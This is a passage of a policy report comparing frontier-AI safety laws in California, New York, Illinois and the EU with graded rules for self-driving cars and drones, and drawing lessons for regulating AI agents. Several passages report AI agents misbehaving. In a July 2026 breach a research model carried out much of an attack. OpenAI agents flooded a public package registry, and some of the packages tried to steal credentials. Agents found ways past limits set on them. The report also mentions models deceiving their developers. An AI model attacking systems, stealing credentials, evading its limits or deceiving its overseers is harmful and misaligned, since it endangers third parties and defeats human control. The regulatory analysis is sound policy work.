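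All three laws apply to a developer that has trained a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks, and "designed for generality of output", in the words of *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Coverage therefore depends on generality but not on autonomy, which appears only in the definitions of the dangers that developers must look for, such as cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself.

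Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
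| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Further duties for large developers | Summaries of the risks of internal use | Ownership and business details filed with the state | The same filings, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audit is the most important difference. It checks whether the developer complies with the Illinois law, and the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers do not need any state's approval for a model. The Illinois law gives private citizens no right to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

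The state laws apply wherever people in the state can use a developer's models, so a developer can't avoid them by moving out of state. A federal law might override them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a congressional draft from June that would have barred states from regulating model development for three years.

The fines are small for companies of this size. By comparison, the EU's AI Office can charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses an inspection of its AI system. For a company with annual turnover of $36.5 billion, that would be up to $5 million a day.

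### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Because the July 2026 breach injured nobody, it may fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that three of them require physical harm to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge.

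The law also covers only incidents that involve a frontier model. It is not publicly known whether the research model behind most of the attack took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If it took less, the law would not cover its part in the attack, however autonomously it behaved. California's governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a broader definition.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model. The company's strongest reason to report was that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, had taken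 part. OpenAI did not report the May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes applying California's reporting duty to developers instead of individual models. A company that had trained one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including small and unreleased ones. This would fix the problem for OpenAI, but not for a laboratory that had never crossed the compute threshold.

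### The test systems side by side

The table adds two cases to the four test systems: a narrow tool that ranks job applicants, and an agent that a small firm builds on another company's model.

| System | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Aguirre's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Exempt if solely for scientific research; otherwise usually no duties | Not covered | RT-1 |
| Driverless taxi | High-risk, but mainly under vehicle law | Not covered | RT-2 if it drives as well as a professional |
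| General chat model | Systemic-risk duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP; transparency duties; possibly high-risk | Covered above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | RT-3 if customers can easily make it act |
| General coding agent | The same model duties; system duties depend on its purpose | Covered above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | RT-3 |
| Hiring tool | High-risk | Not covered | RT-0, or RT-1 if it matches expert recruiters |
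| Small firm's agent | Model duties for the model's developer; system duties for the firm | Only the model's developer, above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | RT-3 |

The protein predictor is lightly regulated everywhere. The expert virology program might be too, which is more worrying. It is too narrow for SB 53. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act mentions biological sequences as an input the Commission should consider, but the Commission can only designate general-purpose models. Aguirre would at least make an exception for the virology program.

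The EU avoids the overlap that Aguirre's plan creates for the taxi. The AI Act classifies such a vehicle as high-risk but leaves the detailed duties to vehicle law, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes that law.

The chat model and the coding agent share a model, so the same model-level duties apply to both in the EU and California. At the system level, the rules may even be lighter for the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A chat model whose provider never ruled out screening job applicants could therefore be high-risk, while a coding agent sold strictly for software work would not be, even though it runs all day with a company's passwords.

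*Boiling the Frog* (2026) warns that the same guidelines could make every general-purpose model high-risk, because they treat AI systems linked through their actions as one system. That seems unlikely, because linking a model to a database does not make the combination high-risk unless someone intends it for a high-risk use.

### The hiring tool and the vending machine

Aguirre's scheme and the EU AI Act disagree most clearly about the hiring tool. Aguirre's scheme requires little or nothing of the developer because the tool does one thing and a manager makes the final decision. The EU classifies it as high-risk because it can unfairly reject thousands of people who never chose to use it and may never learn why. That harm has little to do with autonomy. A country that replaced the EU's list of uses with Aguirre's tiers would be better protected against runaway agents, but job applicants would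 lose most of their protection.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the opposite problem. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version in the Wall Street Journal's office lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a shop is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so an agent that managed a whole chain of shops would not be high-risk either. Aguirre would probably put a capable version in RT-3.

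The EU's approach is reasonable for a vending machine, where the owner bears any financial loss and can unplug it. It is less convincing for an agent that can reach other people's servers, because the danger comes from what the agent can do rather than from the job its provider describes.

### A small firm's agent

Suppose a five-person firm takes another company's model, which only answers questions, and gives it a browser, a memory and access to customers' bank accounts. The firm sells the result as an assistant that pays bills unattended. New York's law doesn't apply to the firm because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The model's developer may have to publish a safety report, but it cannot test the assistant before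 the firm builds it.

The EU at least makes the firm responsible as the provider of a system. Paying bills is not a listed high-risk use, so the firm would have few duties at first. If it later offered an agent that also decided who gets a loan, that agent would be high-risk, and the firm would need details that only the model's developer has. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the firm and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the firm will get.

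A firm that instead turns somebody else's finished chatbot into a high-risk system can also demand documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing. But the provider owes none of these if it has clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system, as most providers presumably will.

The EU's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities generally supervise the rest. Two nearly identical agents could therefore have different regulators if one came from the model's developer and the other from a customer.

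### Whether training compute still tracks capability

Compute thresholds made sense when a bigger training run was the main way to build a better model. They also apply to few companies. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP now, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

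But the link between training compute and capability is getting weaker. The Institute for Law & AI expected that better algorithms would soon produce models trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that outperform the frontier models of the time. The Claude models that Anthropic trained below that threshold in 2026 suggest this is already happening. If Anthropic counts computation as the statutes do, those models are not frontier models in California and will not be in New York or Illinois. Some may exceed the EU's lower threshold, and the Commission could designate the others as posing systemic risk.

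Updating a compute threshold is hard because the right change depends on what the law is meant to cover. Suppose a model's capability depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is its training compute and *A* measures how efficiently its developer's methods use that compute. As *A* grows, a model with the same *C* becomes more capable, so a law meant to keep covering the same capability must lower its threshold in proportion to 1/*A*. If the law is meant to cover only the leading models, its threshold must instead rise as the largest training runs grow.

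These two goals soon require different thresholds. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the image-recognition study Aguirre cites, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations should fall to 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years to catch the same capability. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold should instead rise to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> over the same period to catch only the leaders.

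The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper computation makes large training runs more common, which is a reason to raise it if the tier is meant for the leading models, so the Commission has to decide which models the tier is for. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, a lower threshold makes more sense, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous after a rival builds a better one. However, a lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, whose developers would need a quick way to get an exemption.

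Under the EU AI Act, a developer can contest the presumption that a model above the training-compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The state laws have no comparable way to add a single dangerous model, so legislators or regulators would first have to change the definition of which models are covered.

### Comparing the triggers

No trigger does well on every count.

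| Trigger | Certainty before training | Ease of measurement | Link to harm | Resistance to evasion | Resistance to obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Good for narrow tools, poor for general ones | Easy, from the provider's documents | Strong for the listed uses | Weak, since the provider describes the purpose | Fair, if lawmakers update the list |
| Training compute | Good | Easy for the developer, harder for outsiders | Weakening | Fair | Poor |
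| Developer's revenue | Good | Easy | Weak | Good | Good |
| Tested capability | Poor | Hard | Strong | Fair, if outsiders run the tests | Good, if the tests keep up |
| Autonomy and generality | Fair | Hard, with no agreed test | Strong for loss of control, weak for bias and misuse | Weak, unless testers add tools | Good |

Revenue looks best in the table except on the most important point, which is how well it identifies dangerous models. Using revenue spares small companies expensive paperwork, but a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing could train the world's most dangerous model without counting as a large developer under any of the state laws. New York originally defined large developers by compute, which would have covered such a laboratory, but dropped that definition to match California.

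Classifying a system by its intended use identifies who might get hurt, but a provider can change the classification by rewriting the manual. Training compute is harder to fake because buying chips and using electricity leave records. A developer can still stay below a compute threshold by stopping a training run just short of it, or by training a small model on a larger one's answers if the law doesn't count the compute used to train both.

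Autonomy is the easiest property to change after release, as the small firm's agent shows. Testing the model alone would miss autonomy added later, so testers should give the model the tools a customer could easily add. The EU's code of practice already calls for developers of systemic-risk models to test them with such tools. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company can limit what California learns about its internal models by assessing their risks less thoroughly.

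Since the triggers become measurable at different times, a law could use each at the stage where it works best. Compute and revenue figures are available before training, so they can determine who must notify an authority. Tests of capability and autonomy can then determine what the developer must prove before release, and a list of sensitive uses can set the duties of whoever deploys the system. A small laboratory with an unusually efficient method would still not have to notify anyone before training. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless projects, so the notice should be short and free.

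## Self-driving cars: duties that change with the level of automation

Regulators of self-driving cars have an agreed scale of automation, which AI regulators lack. SAE International, an engineering body, first published it in 2014. The scale sorts driving systems by who drives and who has to supervise, so a legislature can impose duties that begin when a company's software takes over from a person.

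### Who drives and who supervises

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, divides driving into separate jobs. One is steering and controlling the speed. Another is watching the road and reacting to what happens there. The third, which engineers call the fallback, is taking over or bringing the car to a safe stop if the system fails or meets conditions it was not designed for.

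| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system each do one | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
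| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

At level 2 the driver has to supervise constantly, even if the car steers itself for an hour. At level 3 the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over, because it can stop safely by itself.

The limited conditions in which a system is designed to drive, such as dry motorways at under 40 miles per hour, are called its operational design domain. A system's level is not very informative without its domain. Airport shuttles on fenced tracks have run at level 4 for decades, and they are much easier to build than a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather.

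Each level of automation describes a feature, and one car can have features at several levels. It might offer level 1 cruise control, a level 3 system for traffic jams and level 4 parking. The car's level at any moment depends on which of these is switched on.

SAE International did not design the scale to measure danger. SAE states that level 4 is not "better" than level 3, and that nobody should call a feature unsafe for falling short of some level. A level 2 system at 75 miles per hour can easily do more harm than a level 4 shuttle at 15.

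The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, because no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. How people actually use the feature doesn't change the level or their role. A driver who stops watching the road at level 2 is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep at level 3 still has the job of taking over. Basing the level on design makes the scale clear enough for lawyers to use, but it also lets a company assign people a job that many of them will not do.

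### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates levels 3 to 5 and issues a separate permit for each of three stages: testing with a trained driver in the seat, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Under rules announced on April 28 in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company developing a driverless car must complete 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages before it applies for deployment. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles.

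The company must also submit a safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV will judge the substance of the safety case and may hire outside experts to help. Before it allows deployment, the DMV must find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk".

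The safety case has to provide most of the evidence, because 50,000 miles is a short test. Covering that distance without a serious failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. American drivers kill roughly one person every 80 million miles. To show directly that its car does better, a company would need to drive it about 240 million miles without a death.

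The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* ties a company's permission to deploy self-driving cars to a named operating domain, and the company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also show that it can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. To change the level of automation or certain operating conditions, it needs a new approval, with an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 more test miles.

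The test taxi is a level 4 system. Having remote staff does not change that as long as they only advise it and it can stop safely without them. To operate commercially, it needs the DMV's deployment permit and separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

Since July 2026, the police have been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, or their operation in bad weather, instead of taking every car off the road.

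### The United Kingdom and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 draws one line, roughly between SAE levels 2 and 3, instead of using the levels themselves. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road in order to intervene immediately. Such a vehicle needs government authorization, which makes a particular company answerable for how it drives. It must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

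The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offense if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance, and it ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. If the car travels without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

The immunity covers only criminal charges. An injured person claims compensation under a 2018 law, which makes the car's insurer pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. In 2025 the British government said it would allow trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and put the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

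Germany has separate rules for levels 3 and 4. Since 2017, the driver of a level 3 car has been allowed to turn away from traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals or when the need is obvious. A 2021 law allows level 4 vehicles on public roads within defined areas, provided a federal agency approves the vehicle and a state authority approves the area. A "technical supervisor", who may work remotely, must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers that it proposes.

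In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes, whether or not it is automated. If an automated driving function causes the accident, the limit on that liability for death and injury doubles from €5 million to €10 million. In Britain, by contrast, automation relieves the person in the car of much of the responsibility.

### No federal statute yet

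The United States has no federal statute specifically on autonomous vehicle safety. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would set national safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026. Representative Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

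A proposal on driverless trucks got much further. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transportation bill that would require truck makers to show, through a safety case, that their vehicles perform at least as safely as human-driven ones. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the bill borrows definitions from J3016 and would require a level 3 truck to have a qualified person in the driver's seat.

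Congress had not passed the bill by the November elections. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) wants Congress to abandon the bill, but reports that the committee's likely Democratic leader plans to use it as a starting point next year. Until Congress acts, each state decides whether a driverless car needs a permit.

### Cruise loses its permits

The most important use of California's permit system so far was against Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

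The car moved the second time to attempt a safe stop. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. At level 4, nobody was in the driver's seat to notice the mistake. A person sitting there would probably have known that a woman was under the car.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

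Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. Because the DMV had granted that permit separately, it could withdraw just the permissions that depended on trusting the software. It acted in three weeks, without waiting for a lawsuit or proving negligence.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The company stopped driverless operations across the country, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive. Federal regulators later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

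The case also shows how much a licensing authority depends on what the company tells it. The new rules require reports of system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, but most of that information still comes from the companies.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A company that stays at level 2 avoids the permits, but it can still be liable for a crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, a level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

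Under J3016, McGee was the driver throughout. He admitted that he had not been watching the road, and he had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, had done too little to keep drivers attentive and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for.

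In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million and that punitive damages were $200 million, about $243 million in total. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share.

The trial judge left the verdict in place, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $172 million.

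The jury did not have to say which argument persuaded it, but the argument about roads shows a gap in the level system. Under J3016, level 3 and 4 features are expected to enforce the limits of their own operating domains, but level 2 features are not. California's certification rule also applies only from level 3 up. A driver can therefore switch on a level 2 feature where it was not meant to work, and only products liability or a safety recall gives the manufacturer a reason to prevent this.

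### Why companies stay at level 2

A level 2 feature needs no permit, test miles or safety case in California, and if the car crashes, the driver usually takes most of the blame. A company can therefore keep adding abilities and sell the result as nearly self-driving, while still telling the owner to watch the road.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that it didn't need one because a person in each car was supervising. California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018, an Uber test car there killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, while its test driver was looking away from the road.

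Uber's argument now fails under J3016, which classifies a feature being developed for level 4 as level 4 during testing too, even with a driver on board. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise covers any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at levels 3 to 5. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the department can use demonstrations, reports from other agencies and the news media, so it does not have to accept the company's label. But the rule does not cover a feature that really is designed to need a supervisor, however rarely the supervisor has to act.

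A feature that relies on the driver to correct its mistakes can improve without reducing crashes. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and an alert driver fails to correct one in 1,000, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the feature until it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles. The driver now sees about one mistake a year, stops paying attention, and fails to correct one in ten, so the car still crashes once every 100,000 miles.

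These numbers are invented, but researchers have observed the change in behavior. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, volunteers drove a Volvo with a level 2 system for a month. By the end they were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the beginning. The study was small, but crash investigations also suggest that drivers using these systems pay too little attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had good enough data to assess 109 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something ahead of it. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the danger at least five seconds before impact.

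That shows many drivers were not doing the job that level 2 assigns them. It does not prove that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA had no reliable way to compare those crashes with similar driving without Autopilot.

One of regulators' two responses has been to make cars check that the driver is paying attention. Under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. The agency opened a new inquiry four months later because crashes continued. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 level 2 systems and found 11 poor and none good.

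The other response is to restrict what companies claim. Britain's 2024 act makes it a crime to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself, unless the government has authorized it to do so. California also bars companies from presenting a level 2 feature as autonomous. The state's DMV brought a case against Tesla over its advertising, and Tesla avoided a suspension of its sales there, according to a headline in Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

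Neither response removes the commercial reason to stay at level 2. Mercedes-Benz won approval for a level 3 system in Germany in 2021 and later in California, but German newspapers reported in January 2026 that it was leaving the system out of its revised S-Class because of high costs and weak demand. The company kept developing a more capable level 2 system. Verdicts like the one in *Benavides* make level 2 more expensive. Legislators could undo that effect. A Florida senator proposed a bill this year to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but it died in committee in March.

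A better remedy would be to create separate duties for level 2. The law could require manufacturers to show that ordinary drivers still supervise the feature properly after months of use, and to block the feature outside the conditions it was designed for. These duties would apply whether or not the company admits that the car drives itself.

### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Several researchers have built scales for AI agents on the same pattern. The best known comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which Feng and colleagues wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Like J3016, it defines each level by the person's role.

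| Level | The user's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs everything, and the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, faces a high risk or needs approval |
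| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch the logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a company could run a very capable model at level 2 and a weak one at level 5. They suggest that an outside body could issue certificates that state the highest level an agent may operate at. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for businesses that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

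The scales do not agree, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several of them. On one scale, the AI system is the consultant at level 2, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant at level 3. Another scale separates its first two levels by whether the system can do one automated task or a range of them, which is a measure of generality. A law that referred to "level 3" would need to name the scale it was using.

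Part of the car model would suit AI agents well. A law could require every agent to have a named person or company responsible for it at each stage of a job. It could also copy the British rule on handovers. If an agent requests a handover, the user would become responsible only after having enough time and information to take over. If the agent sent the request at 3 a.m. and went ahead at 3:01, its developer would remain responsible.

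Inattention is a problem for AI agents too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question how to keep level 4 users from giving meaningless approvals. The incentive to claim a lower level would be at least as strong as it is for cars, since a developer could add an approval button, call its product level 4, and let customers decide how often the button appears. The test coding agent would be at level 5 if it worked through the night without asking the engineer anything. If it stopped before every risky step, it would be at level 4, but it might stop at midnight and wait until the engineer came back the next evening.

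Most of California's other rules depend on the operating domain, and a general agent has no fixed domain. A self-driving taxi can use its maps and sensors to check whether it is still in San Francisco and whether it is snowing, but the coding agent has no comparable way to recognize that a server belongs to a stranger. Test miles on a city's streets are good evidence of how a car will drive there next month, but 50,000 database jobs are weak evidence of what the agent will do when asked to manage a payroll.

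Stopping is also a car's standard way to fail safely, although the Cruise crash shows that this can go wrong. The right fallback for an agent depends on the task, since stopping halfway through a bank transfer may do more damage than finishing it. A developer would have to work out a safe stopping point for each kind of task, which it cannot do for tasks it has not anticipated.

An agent's level also doesn't show how much damage it can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses two scales, one for who approves the agent's actions and another for how far those actions reach. According to the paper, whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorized it. An agent that deletes a company's only backup does the same harm whether or not an engineer approved the deletion.

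For an AI agent, the best substitute for a car's operating domain may be a set of limits for each job, such as access to two named servers for one night. A regulator could then license the agent together with those limits, much as Germany approves both a level 4 vehicle and, separately, the area where it operates. Something other than the agent would have to enforce the limits, because an agent that can write programs may find a way past them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The limits would also reduce the generality that customers pay for.

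## Drones: categories set by the risk of the flight

European drone law regulates flights as well as aircraft, so it already approves machines together with limits for a particular job. The same drone may need no permission to fly over an empty field but months of paperwork to fly over a town. The United States is building its own graded scheme for flights beyond the pilot's sight.

### Open, specific and certified

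*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* sorts drone flights into three categories. Flights in the open category need no permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 meters of the ground and, with minor exceptions, remain in its pilot's sight. It must not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. Heavier drones in this category must also keep farther from bystanders.

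| Subcategory | Drone | Distance from bystanders | Pilot's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Under 250 g | May fly over individuals, but not crowds | Reads the instructions |
| A1 | Under 900 g, in class C1 | Pilot must not expect to fly over anyone | Online course and exam |
| A2 | Under 4 kg, in class C2 | 30 m, or 5 m in low-speed mode | Practical training and a second exam |
| A3 | Under 25 kg | 150 m from built-up and recreational areas, with nobody in danger | Online course and exam |

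A flight that breaks any of these limits normally falls into the specific category. Its operator must assess the risks and get an authorization from the national aviation authority, which must give reasons if it refuses. For a few standard scenarios, such as flying a small drone out of sight over sparsely populated land, the operator only has to declare that it will take specified precautions. An operator can also earn a certificate that lets it approve some of its own flights.

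The certified category covers flights that carry people, and some flights over crowds or with dangerous goods. The aircraft and its operator both need certificates, and the pilot may need a license, much as in crewed aviation. An authority can require certification for any other flight if nothing less would control the risk.

### A delivery flight, step by step

Operators in the specific category can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) method. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, adopted version 2.5 in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). EASA's June 2026 rulebook includes that version, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules for unmanned aircraft*.

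SORA's target is less than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. To meet it, a drone that kills *d* people on average each time it goes out of control must do so less than 10<sup>−6</sup>/*d* times per hour. If one such failure in 1,000 would kill somebody, the limit is one failure per 1,000 hours. Over an area with ten times as many people, the limit is one per 10,000 hours. SORA replaces this calculation with scores, in which one point of ground risk usually stands for about a tenfold change.

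Suppose a hospital wants to send medicines by drone across a suburb to a nursing home. The drone is 2.5 meters across, has a top speed of 30 meters per second, and will fly beyond its pilot's sight.

1. **Describe the flight.** The hospital maps the route, a margin for dealing with faults, and a strip of ground where a failing drone should come down.
2. **Score the ground risk.** The most crowded part of that area has just under 5,000 people per square kilometer. For a drone of this size and speed, that gives a score of 6. Over small farms it would be 4.
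3. **Subtract for precautions on the ground.** Most people below are indoors, and the drone is unlikely to break through a roof, which takes off one point. A parachute takes off another if the hospital has good enough evidence that it works. The final score is 4.
4. **Classify the air risk.** The classes run from a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to d. A low flight over a town outside controlled airspace starts in class c.
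5. **Reduce the air risk by planning.** The hospital shows that few aircraft use this corridor at the hours it has chosen, so the authority accepts class b.
6. **Avoid the remaining aircraft.** In class b, the drone needs a fairly basic way to detect other aircraft and get out of their way, usually by descending quickly.
7. **Find the assurance level.** A ground score of 4 and air class b give level III on a scale from I to VI. A higher level requires stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control.
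8. **Check the surroundings.** The hospital looks at where the drone could go in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 kilometers. Basic containment is enough here unless more than 40,000 people gather within a kilometer of the flight zone, for example at a football match.
9. **Meet the safety objectives.** SORA has 17 of them, on matters such as maintenance, crew training and bad weather. The assurance level determines how effective each precaution must be and how strong the proof. For the weakest proof, the hospital's own declaration is usually enough. For the strongest, the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim.
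10. **Submit the safety case.** The hospital puts the argument and evidence together, and the authority decides.

The two precautions on the ground make a large difference to who checks the drone's design.

| Version of the flight, in air class b | Ground score | Assurance level | Proof that the design is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions on the ground | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
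| Credit for people being indoors | 5 | IV | Design verification by EASA |
| The same, with a parachute | 4 | III | Designer's statement, if the national authority accepts it |

A drone maker therefore has a good reason to fit a parachute, which can save its customers an EASA design review. But even a level III authorization takes time. sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization for Urban BVLOS* (2026) reproduces the operator's announcement of Spain's first, which covers urban deliveries and took nearly a year of work.

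### Automatic and autonomous drones

An automatic drone follows a route its operator set before takeoff, and a pilot must be ready to take over if something unexpected happens. An autonomous drone can handle unexpected emergencies without a pilot. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) explains that automatic drones can fly in any category, but autonomous drones cannot fly in the open category, where nobody checks drone designs thoroughly enough to trust them without a pilot.

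The regulation defines autonomy slightly differently, calling a flight autonomous if the pilot cannot intervene, regardless of what the drone can do. A drone that could handle every emergency but had a working override would be autonomous by EASA's description, but its flight would not be autonomous under the regulation. The regulation's definition is easier to check because an inspector can quickly test an override.

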